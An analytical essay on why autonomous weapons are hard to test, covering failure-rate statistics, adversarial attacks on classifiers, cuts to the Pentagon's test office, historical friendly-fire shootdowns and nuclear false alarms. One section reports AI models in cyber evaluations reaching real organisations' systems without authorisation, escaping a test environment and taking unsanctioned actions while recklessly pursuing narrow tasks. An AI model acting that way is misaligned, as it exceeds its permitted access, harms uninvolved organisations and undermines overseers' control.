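Suppose a weapon has the same probability *p* of a mistaken attack in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A clean record cannot prove that *p* is zero, but it makes high values implausible. To find the usual 95 percent upper bound, one asks which *p* would produce a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

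(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a weapon completes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty clean trials therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below 10 percent, and 300 that it is probably below 1 percent. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials in total if one fails.

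This partly answers Meier's question at Sanremo about whether an autonomous weapon would need 10,000 tests or 10 million. Ten thousand tests without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 3,300, and ten million support a limit of about 1 in 3.3 million. The answer is partial because someone still has to decide which limit is low enough.

Even 1 in 10,000 may not be. At exactly that rate, 50,000 engagement decisions produce five expected failures, and the chance of at least one is

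1 − 0.9999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

A decision here means any time the weapon chooses whether to attack. A hundred boats that each assess ten vessels a day would make 50,000 decisions in 50 days. The ten boats at the shoal would have to patrol for more than eight years without a mistaken attack to show, by patrols alone, that they make fewer than one per 10,000 boat-days.

The formula is too pessimistic if testers know something else about the weapon. If a steel stop prevents a gun from turning towards its own ship's bridge, testers don't need 30,000 trials to establish that the gun won't fire at the bridge. Testers can also stage hard cases, but only those they have thought of. If a noisy motor launch rushes at a boat only once in a thousand patrols, a hundred staged approaches show as much about that danger as 100,000 ordinary patrols would.

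### Why real trials are weaker evidence

Test runs are rarely independent. Suppose a simulator runs 30 scenes a thousand times each, changing only trivial details, and the weapon does the same thing every time a scene repeats. If it never fails, the testers have 30,000 successful runs but only 30 independent pieces of evidence. If the scenes it encounters in war are drawn from the same source as the test scenes, the weapon could still fail in up to about 10 percent of them.

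A good result on a test range can also be misleading because conditions in war are different. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 percent of enemy radars and mistakes 1 percent of other objects for radars. On a range with 50 radars and 50 other objects, it would pick out about 48 objects, and 99 percent of its choices would be right. In a district with five radars and 1,000 other objects, the same error rates would lead it to pick out about five radars and ten other objects, so two-thirds of its attacks would be mistaken.

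An enemy makes the problem worse because it can choose the conditions the weapon meets. Suppose a certain decoy fools the munition every time, but something like it appears by chance in at most one flight in a million, so tests will almost certainly miss it. Once the enemy discovers the decoy, it can put one on every roof, and the failure rate measured in testing no longer predicts how often the munition will fail. Testers can employ people to play the enemy, but they have months and a limited budget, while a real enemy may have years and captured munitions to study.

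### Why learned systems are harder to test

None of this is limited to machine learning. The Department of Defense regards systems that follow hand-written rules as ordinary software, which testers can examine with ordinary methods. The boats at the shoal are such a system, since they follow a written rule about distance, speed and a warning. Testers could establish very reliably that the boats fire at any small craft that comes close at thirty knots and ignores the warning. They would then need to find out which craft, other than the intended targets, might also behave that way.

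It is hard to establish in advance what a weapon with a learned classifier will do. Testers usually try a physical system at selected points and assume it behaves similarly in between. If a missile flies well at 5,000 and at 7,000 metres, it will probably fly well at 6,000. Its behaviour can change suddenly, as it does near the speed of sound, but physicists know where to expect such changes. For most learned systems, no theory predicts where they will occur. According to the guidebook, failures may be scattered throughout the range of normal use instead of at its edges.

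Standard test designs, which sample a limited number of points and estimate the rest statistically, therefore tend to overestimate how predictable a learned system is. DOT&E still recommends these designs, and they remain a sensible way to measure average performance. But the fear of accidental war concerns worst-case behavior, for which the guidebook suggests adversarial searches. In these, a program repeatedly alters the input, using each result to choose the next change, until it finds a failure. This finds faults better than random trials do, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret, because it may have looked in the wrong place.

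Testers may also be unable to repeat a failure. If a tiny difference in the image can change the system's output, sending the same vehicle down the same track on another morning may produce a different result.

Designers can add a safeguard called runtime assurance. A monitor watches the learned component and hands control to a simpler, more dependable system whenever the input appears unlike the training data. For the munition, the simpler system might fly it out to sea. This would help with the lorry in the first snow, if the monitor detected that the training data contained no snow. It would not help with the military radar that guides airliners at a civilian airport, because that radar closely resembles the training data. The monitor and the switch between the two systems would also need testing.

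### Unfamiliar and deceptive inputs

Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. With data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right only about 25 percent of the time. Its reported confidence was still 90 percent, so an operator who relied on that figure would have had no warning of the errors. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data.

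A classifier can do worse on new pictures even if they are meant to be just like the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original method. A wide range of classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the old one. The classifiers that did best on the old set generally also did best on the new one, so the old test could help a buyer choose between models, but it underestimated how often the chosen model would be wrong on new pictures.

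Deliberate deception can do far more damage. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, in a pattern they had computed to make a classifier label it a speed-limit sign. The classifier made that error in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 percent of the video frames they took from a moving car. They knew the classifier's inner workings. An enemy might not, but it can study a weapon's classifier if it recovers an unexploded munition.

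In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts how American engineers spent six days teaching a system to detect approaching people, using a squad of Marines as examples. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted across the field, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight reached it undetected, because the engineers had plenty of data on Marines walking but none on Marines trying to evade detection.

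These systems are years old, and newer models recognise far more. The anecdote about the Marines includes no failure rate, and the Marines were trying to avoid detection, not provoke an attack on somebody else. But in 2025 the Defense Department still listed sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Colijn and Podar also warn that even rigorously tested weapons may behave unpredictably in real conditions.

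### Updates after approval

A weapon's test results apply only to the version tested. If engineers correct a coordinate in an ordinary program, they can usually trace what else the correction affects. This is harder when they retrain a classifier, because retraining may alter thousands or millions of internal numbers at once. According to the Department of Defense, even training twice on the same data can produce two different models. A classifier retrained to recognise snow-covered lorries may therefore be worse at something the old version did well.

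Testers can rerun the old tests automatically after each update, and the manual tells them to automate as much as they can. Rerunning the tests catches known faults that return, but it cannot restore all the evidence for a low failure rate, because the developers may have learned from the old tests. A programme that updated its software every month and ran 30,000 new trials of each version would have to run about 1,000 a day.

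Frequent updates make earlier test results less useful, but they also let an army fix known faults sooner. Before fielding an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon has to show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly if unintended behaviour appears.

The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to success, and it leaves out generative AI until test procedures mature. Yet the Pentagon's guidebook lists automated defensive weapons as an application of reinforcement learning. A separate guidebook on autonomous systems was still in preparation, according to an undated page from DTE&A, the Pentagon office for testing during development.

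### The other side's machine

As Altmann and Sauer pointed out, neither side can test how two opposing swarms would interact unless it has the other's software. Neither will hand its software over, because that would reveal exactly which movements make its boats fire or retreat. Even if both sides exchanged software honestly, it would be out of date after the next update.

Testers therefore build a substitute for the enemy's systems. DOT&E wants more investment in equipment that imitates enemy systems using AI and other new technology. Intelligence about the enemy can improve the imitation, but the test result still depends on guesses about how the enemy's systems will respond. Suppose again that a navy's boats respond to an attack with 10 percent more force than they received. If its testers assume that the rival's boats respond with 20 percent less, the simulated fighting dies down. If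 the rival's boats actually respond with 10 percent more, the real fighting escalates, even though the navy predicted its own boats' behaviour correctly.

Testing an autonomous boat against a copy of itself does not show how it will behave around a foreign boat, because the copy is built on the same assumptions. Two identical boats may both turn to starboard to avoid a collision, but a foreign boat may turn to port and appear to attack.

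A navy can, however, establish some facts that hold whatever the rival does. Suppose simple code counts the rounds a boat has fired and locks the gun after twenty until a person renews permission. Engineers can prove mathematically that, for any sequence of inputs, this code never allows a twenty-first round without renewed permission, provided the hardware works. The guidebook recommends such formal methods as a supplement to physical tests. The proof would establish a limit on how much the boat could fire in an exchange before a person decided whether it should continue, but it would not show whom the first twenty rounds would hit.

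### Limiting the weapon to what the tests cover

Defenders of autonomous weapons reasonably reply that much of this problem can be avoided by limiting a weapon to the tasks, places and times in which tests have shown how it behaves. A narrow task makes thorough testing possible. If a gun's decision depends on a target's speed, course and distance, testers who try ten values of each need 1,000 combinations. If a munition's decision depends on 20 features of a city, they need 10²⁰, and a camera image has far more than 20 features. Software also has less to distinguish at sea than elsewhere, because few harmless objects fly just above the waves towards a warship at the speed of a missile.

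Meier's premise is reasonable for weapons like these. It is much less reasonable for a munition that uses a learned classifier to search a town for hours, and the gun's good record at sea is no evidence for the premise there. The restrictions also have to hold in practice, even when navigation signals are false or commanders move a weapon somewhere new. Airliners and friendly aircraft can enter the area that a defensive system monitors, and some well-tested systems have had serious accidents.

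Restricting autonomous weapons to the conditions they were tested in also has a drawback, because militaries want autonomy partly for places that are the hardest to learn about in advance. A state that followed this restriction strictly would have to keep the armed boats in harbour, even though the navy bought them for use at the shoal.

### What a lawyer can learn from test data

Test data can give a numerical answer to part of the lawyer's question about whether users can make a weapon discriminate between civilian and military targets. Suppose testers send a munition past 600 civilian vehicles and it attacks none. By the 3/*n* rule, its chance of attacking any one civilian vehicle is probably below 0.5 percent. At that upper limit, the expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.01 if the munition passes two civilian vehicles on a desert track, and five if it passes 1,000 in a town. The lawyer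 might approve it for the desert and, for towns, ask for more tests or a ban on its use.

An overall accuracy figure is of little use for this purpose, because missing an enemy radar and attacking an ambulance both count as errors even though the law treats them very differently. The lawyer needs a list of the errors by type and setting, and a list of the settings that nobody tested. Some of this information should be available, since the Department of Defense requires test plans to include "model cards" and "data cards", short documents that describe a model's known limits and the sources of its data.

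Whether five expected attacks on civilian vehicles would be legally excessive depends on the military gain, which no range test measures. Test results also do not show how a foreign government would respond to one mistaken attack.

Reviewers should also return to the data after the weapon enters service. In its 2016 briefing, Article 36 drew on other fields of regulation to suggest that evidence of harm should automatically trigger a new review and that some results should be published. The Pentagon's manual comes close to the first idea with its criteria for retesting. But those criteria cover the system's performance, and a lawyer could still miss a change to the software or place of use she had approved if nobody told her about it.

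### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

Reviewers depend on testers who are free to report bad results. Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had reached troops or moved forward despite poor testing, including the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services run their own operational tests, and DOT&E reviews the plans and results for the programmes on its oversight list. It reports to both Congress and the defense secretary.

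On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He wanted to remove redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and expected to save $300 million a year. The office had previously had 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

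The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June. Staff said they had more programmes than before, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They thought this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

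The office has since regained some of its positions. GAO's figures for each unit add up to 89 positions just before the order (other accounts give 126), 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. By January 2026, the cyber unit had nine positions, down from ten before the order, but the land warfare unit had only five, down from 19. The number of weapons programmes on the office's list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025.

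Much of the new equipment may never reach that list. By February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a route for rapid prototyping and fielding, according to a letter to Hegseth that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August. Staff told GAO they feared the services could use this route to avoid some tests. An autonomous weapon bought that way would still need its reviews under Directive 3000.09 unless exempt, but the reviewing officials might have less independent evidence.

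The cuts weaken the American example Meier relied on, because his account assumed that somebody would establish a weapon's reliability before the lawyers reviewed it. They do not show that any particular weapon is unsafe, and the services may test some weapons well without supervision. The office also plans to overhaul its test manuals to support faster purchases, so the rules for testing AI may change too.

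Outsiders now have less chance to judge the results. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. At the end of August, Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that members of Congress were demanding an explanation. The watchdog group POGO found that anyone who knew the old web addresses could still open many of the office's documents.

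## What has happened when automated weapons failed

Before 2003, Army tests showed that Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, could mistake one kind of flying object for another. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that the developers did not fully fix this in later software and that the crews' training did not cover it. The Army still had not corrected the weakness when the invasion of Iraq began in 2003. During the invasion, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, killing three airmen.

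### A Tornado over Kuwait

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Its main task in Iraq was to shoot down ballistic missiles, but crews could also use it to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as the Harpy does.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a Patriot battery's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery's crew. The crew sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado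 instantly.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry, which blamed a combination of faults. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, although the known threat from Iraq would have justified much narrower ones. The program worked as written, but its specification was bad. The Tornado also had a hardware fault. Its IFF had failed, probably because it lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew.

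Poor communications made things worse. The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. They also could not see the wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

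The crew followed their rules. US Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board was more critical of the rules and the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the jet's path changed. The remedies included an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every way the equipment could fail.

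### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left the batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires by itself, and one did. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile, but it found a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

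The false track came from interference that the software could not tell from a real missile. The order was a human error, since the officer either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The design made this mistake more likely because the same order meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in the other. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for bringing launchers to ready, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of an older news story. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

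The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes, but it also took Patriot out of the war, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But the board considered the largely automatic procedure a poor match for this war. It suited a heavy missile attack, whereas in Iraq there were nine missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill somebody. The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the IFF system and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

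The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

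The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and missiles, recorded the airliner correctly. The ship's tapes showed that the aircraft climbed steadily and sent a civilian identification code throughout, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). But several of the crew believed they were watching an F-14 fighter dive towards them.

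A badly designed control led an operator to mistake the airliner for an F-14. He selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but the device that read identification signals did not automatically follow the selected aircraft. For almost 90 seconds it kept reading signals from around the airfield, and it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and others accepted the identification.

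Nobody has fully explained why crew members reported a dive. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist thought that stress had led them to distort what they saw to fit the attack they expected, an effect the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The officer who advised the captain on air defence could have checked the altitude on his console, but he relied on the shouted reports and later explained that the data had meant little to him "because I reacted to people".

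The captain had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than a minute to decide. One man stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, saw the same aircraft on his screens and judged that it was not a threat.

This was human error, although poor displays contributed. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed. The investigators recommended that the Navy reassess the screens' design so that crews could display altitude on them. They also recommended training crews amid realistic civilian traffic and looking for the best way to make the identification device follow the selected aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain had acted reasonably given what his crew told him. The air-defence adviser was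 the only officer censured, and the censure was later withdrawn.

The crew of the Vincennes, not its Aegis system, chose the target and decided to fire, though the incident is often cited in arguments against automated weapons. A machine that acted on its sensor data might not have shot down the airliner. However, an attacker could have imitated an airliner's altitude and civilian code, and a program would also have needed a rule for that.

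### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, for a firing exercise at the Lohatla training centre. The gun at the right-hand end jammed. Technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, it swung all the way to the left and fired along the row. Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured.

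Early press accounts described a computerised gun out of control. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun had fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer tried and failed to stop it. But Mosiuoa Lekota, the defence minister, said that the guns were on their manual setting. In that mode the crew aims the barrels and clamps them in place, and the computer does not control their movement.

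A board of inquiry found that a mechanical link between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that the board and the police had ruled out both human negligence and software as causes.

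This was a hardware fault, so it provides almost no evidence about software that selects targets. It does show how a clean record can mislead. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise, and each of its eight guns had fired 500 to 800 rounds without trouble. Those 4,000 or more rounds were good evidence of how guns with sound pins perform, but not of how a gun would perform when its pin was about to break.

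According to the People's Assembly, the army stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns while it looked for the cause. The board recommended inspecting the guns, redesigning them for safer handling and testing them again before the army accepted them back. One flaw had affected a fifth of the guns, a mechanical version of the problem Scharre worries about, in which many machines make the same mistake.

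### Automation bias

The F/A-18 case is the only one in which a weapon clearly fired when nobody had meant it to attack anything. The people who fired on the Tornado chose to do so, but they relied on incorrect information from a machine. Militaries often rely on a human supervisor to prevent both kinds of mistake, so it matters whether supervisors question the machine's output.

Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. People with this bias monitor the system less closely and accept its recommendations without looking for contrary evidence. Years of good performance can encourage the bias and so make supervisors less useful when the system fails. Hawley thinks Patriot crews were prone to it because their training rewarded doing drills quickly and correctly, and because the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had persuaded the Army that it rarely made mistakes.

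Boredom also contributes to these failures. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study of the Patriot shootdowns, described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. They also lose practice at the task the machine has taken over, so they take longer to understand the situation when they have to step in.

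*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, later measured the bias in experiments. Volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to decide from memory whether to fire a drone's missile at one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, volunteers reversed their decision in most cases, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

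The volunteers were not soldiers and could not look at the image again, so it was reasonable for them to seek a second opinion. But the Patriot crew also could not check their picture, and their machine's output appeared certain. Training may help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. They found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to over-trust, and that the bias levelled off among those who knew more.

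Telling crews to distrust the machine would not solve the problem, though, because the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe it. A supervisor has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and Hawley doubts that armies keep operators in the job long enough to learn this. In his experience, a supervised system becomes fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained.

### Whether anyone can stop it in time

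Even a vigilant supervisor needs time to act. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the captain of the Vincennes had less. An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, but White's father said the missiles reached his son's jet in less than ten seconds. Nobody could have stopped the burst of gunfire at Lohatla once it began.

A more recent case shows how losing information leaves a crew less time to decide. On 22 December 2024, during attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement, the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was about to land on an aircraft carrier. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The ship's crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. The people on watch did not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working properly.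 The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been failing for weeks.

The two airmen ejected and survived. About a minute later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. People had called on the cruiser to cease fire, but its crew ignored or did not hear them. The investigators blamed the captain, whose decision they found "neither responsible nor prudent". Human error therefore contributed, along with equipment faults. The Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too, and has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

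The Gettysburg incident is a bad sign for human override, because the supervisors made the mistake themselves and a minute was not enough to correct it. But people have also prevented attacks. The day before the Vincennes disaster, another American warship, the Halsey, warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without shooting. The captain of the Sides considered the airliner's course, its lack of a fighter's radar signals and the record of earlier flights, and concluded that it was no danger.

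Delaying a decision to fire helps only if someone uses the time to get better information. When the airliner was 20 nautical miles away, the captain of the Vincennes refused his adviser's request to fire because nothing in its electronic signals confirmed an attack. He waited until it was about ten miles away, which gave him roughly another minute and a half. He spent that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun, while the information he received about the aircraft got worse.

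Intervening after a weapon's first mistake may be more dependable than intervening during it. The Air Force's ban on Patriot firings and South Africa's halt to its gun exercises both kept the mistakes from being repeated, and neither required anyone to react quickly. But each came after people had died, and a halt is possible only if the owner can still reach the weapon.

### Limits that work without a supervisor

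A designer can also limit the harm in advance, for example by restricting where a weapon can fire. A defence engineer told Engelbrecht that the Lohatla gun seemed to lack its end-stops, which would have cut its power and kept it from swinging outside a set arc. The official inquiry did not blame missing stops, so this is one expert's opinion. But solid stops would have worked within a fraction of a second, faster than any officer could act.

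Ammunition and range also limit the damage an automated weapon can do when it fails. In February 1991 the Phalanx gun on the American frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, locked on to a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. The gun fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri without killing anyone. Both defences worked as designed but interacted badly. A short burst from a gun with a range of a few kilometres could do only limited damage to a battleship.

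The risk that a searching munition will attack the wrong object depends mostly on the area it searches. Suppose there is one harmless object that looks like the target in every 1,000 square kilometres. A munition that searches 500 square kilometres will come across an average of 0.5 such objects, and one that searches 50 will come across an average of 0.05. If the harmless objects move, halving the search time has a similar effect, because fewer of them have time to enter the area. A munition with a single warhead can make at most one mistaken attack.

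Limits such as one attack per weapon need no radio link or alert operator, so they are a good answer to the claim that a failing autonomous weapon will attack uncontrollably. But a hundred weapons with the same flaw could still make a hundred attacks, and even one attack may do serious political damage. The limit can also fail along with the rest of the weapon, as at Lohatla, where the gun turned even though the crew had clamped its barrels.

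### Drones and uncrewed boats in 2025 and 2026

Drones with automatic targeting are now common in Ukraine, but it is hard to find a well-documented case of one attacking the wrong target because of its targeting software. Neither army routinely publishes inquiries into failed drones, and it is rarely possible to tell from a wreck whether the software, the operator or jamming caused the failure.

More is known about weapons that don't work at all. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. This supports the idea that soldiers abandon weapons that fail often, but a drone that misses is a much more visible failure than one that hits somebody else.

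Uncrewed boats have also had accidents. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, according to Reuters, a software fault stopped one boat, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. These boats were not choosing targets, but the accidents happened in planned tests with no enemy present, under easier conditions than any they would meet at the shoal.

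### AI models that attacked real systems during tests

Failures in cyber operations are better documented, at least for 2026. The AI company Anthropic tests whether its Claude models can break into computer networks. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

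In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. In all four, the testers told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and connected it to the real internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to conceal what they did.

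The misconfiguration was a human error, similar to sending a weapon to the wrong area. It does not fully explain the incidents, because a more careful model might have stopped when the evidence no longer fitted its assumptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two come from what the models learned in training.

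In a separate case that involved no misconfiguration, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21 percent), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 11 and 35 percent.

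These models were not weapons, and nobody was physically hurt. A radar-hunting munition does not reason about whether its surroundings are real, so the comparison applies mainly to future weapons that plan their own actions. But in the four misconfigured tests, everyone involved thought the models could not reach the outside world, and they could. An officer who relies on a geographical boundary in a weapon's software could make the same mistake.

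### Secrecy and missing numbers

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from the organisations that had them. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*) and published only a summary. In South Africa, the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reported that the board's report was complete but still unpublished in January 2008. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows that an opposition party was still calling for its release under a later defence minister. Crowe acknowledged only in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

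The known cases are also unrepresentative. They come mostly from the United States, which publishes more than most countries, and from shootdowns that killed people whose deaths no government could ignore. If an autonomous weapon hits a farm building in a war zone, there may be no inquiry. Successful interventions are just as likely to go unrecorded, because when an operator cancels a bad attack there is no wreckage to investigate. Hawley heard of several near misses by Patriot in 1991, but only as anecdotes.

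A failure rate also requires a count of the occasions on which the weapon could have failed, and the choice of count can make the same weapon look dangerous or remarkably safe. For Patriot in the 2003 war, two mistakes in 11 engagements by American units give a rate of 18 percent. The same two mistakes in 41,000 friendly flights give a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate lower than one in a million.

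Two shootdowns are also too few to give a precise rate. Even if every flight carried the same independent risk, two in 41,000 flights would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often most other autonomous weapons have been switched on.

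## Whether accidents and false alarms lead to war

The airmen whose jets Patriot shot down and the soldiers who died at Lohatla were killed by their own side's weapons, so their governments had no enemy to retaliate against. A malfunction can start a war only if it hits another country and that country's leaders mistake it for an attack and respond with force. Leaders have had to decide whether to treat an incident as an attack several times, mostly after a faulty warning and occasionally after a real missile went astray.

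### False warnings of nuclear attack

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, indicated a huge Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that missile crews went on their highest alert and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), it took six minutes to determine that satellite data did not confirm the attack.

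Robert Gates, a White House staff member who later became defense secretary, retold Zbigniew Brzezinski's version in his memoirs. Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning reporting 250 missiles, then another reporting 2,200. Carter would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning him when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing.

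According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. Press reports had instead blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake. Officers doubted the warning from the start, partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm and radar sites reported no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

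The false warnings of 1980 came from a failed 46-cent chip. NORAD's routine messages normally reported "000" missiles, but the fault replaced some of the zeros with twos, so commanders read that 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles were coming. The first incident, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to Carter. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour, and bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles on the displays kept changing, seemingly at random, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, and the sensors showed nothing. Engineers modified the program to catch the error, but it got through again three days later. The Joint Chiefs then told commanders not to raise their forces' readiness on such computer data alone.

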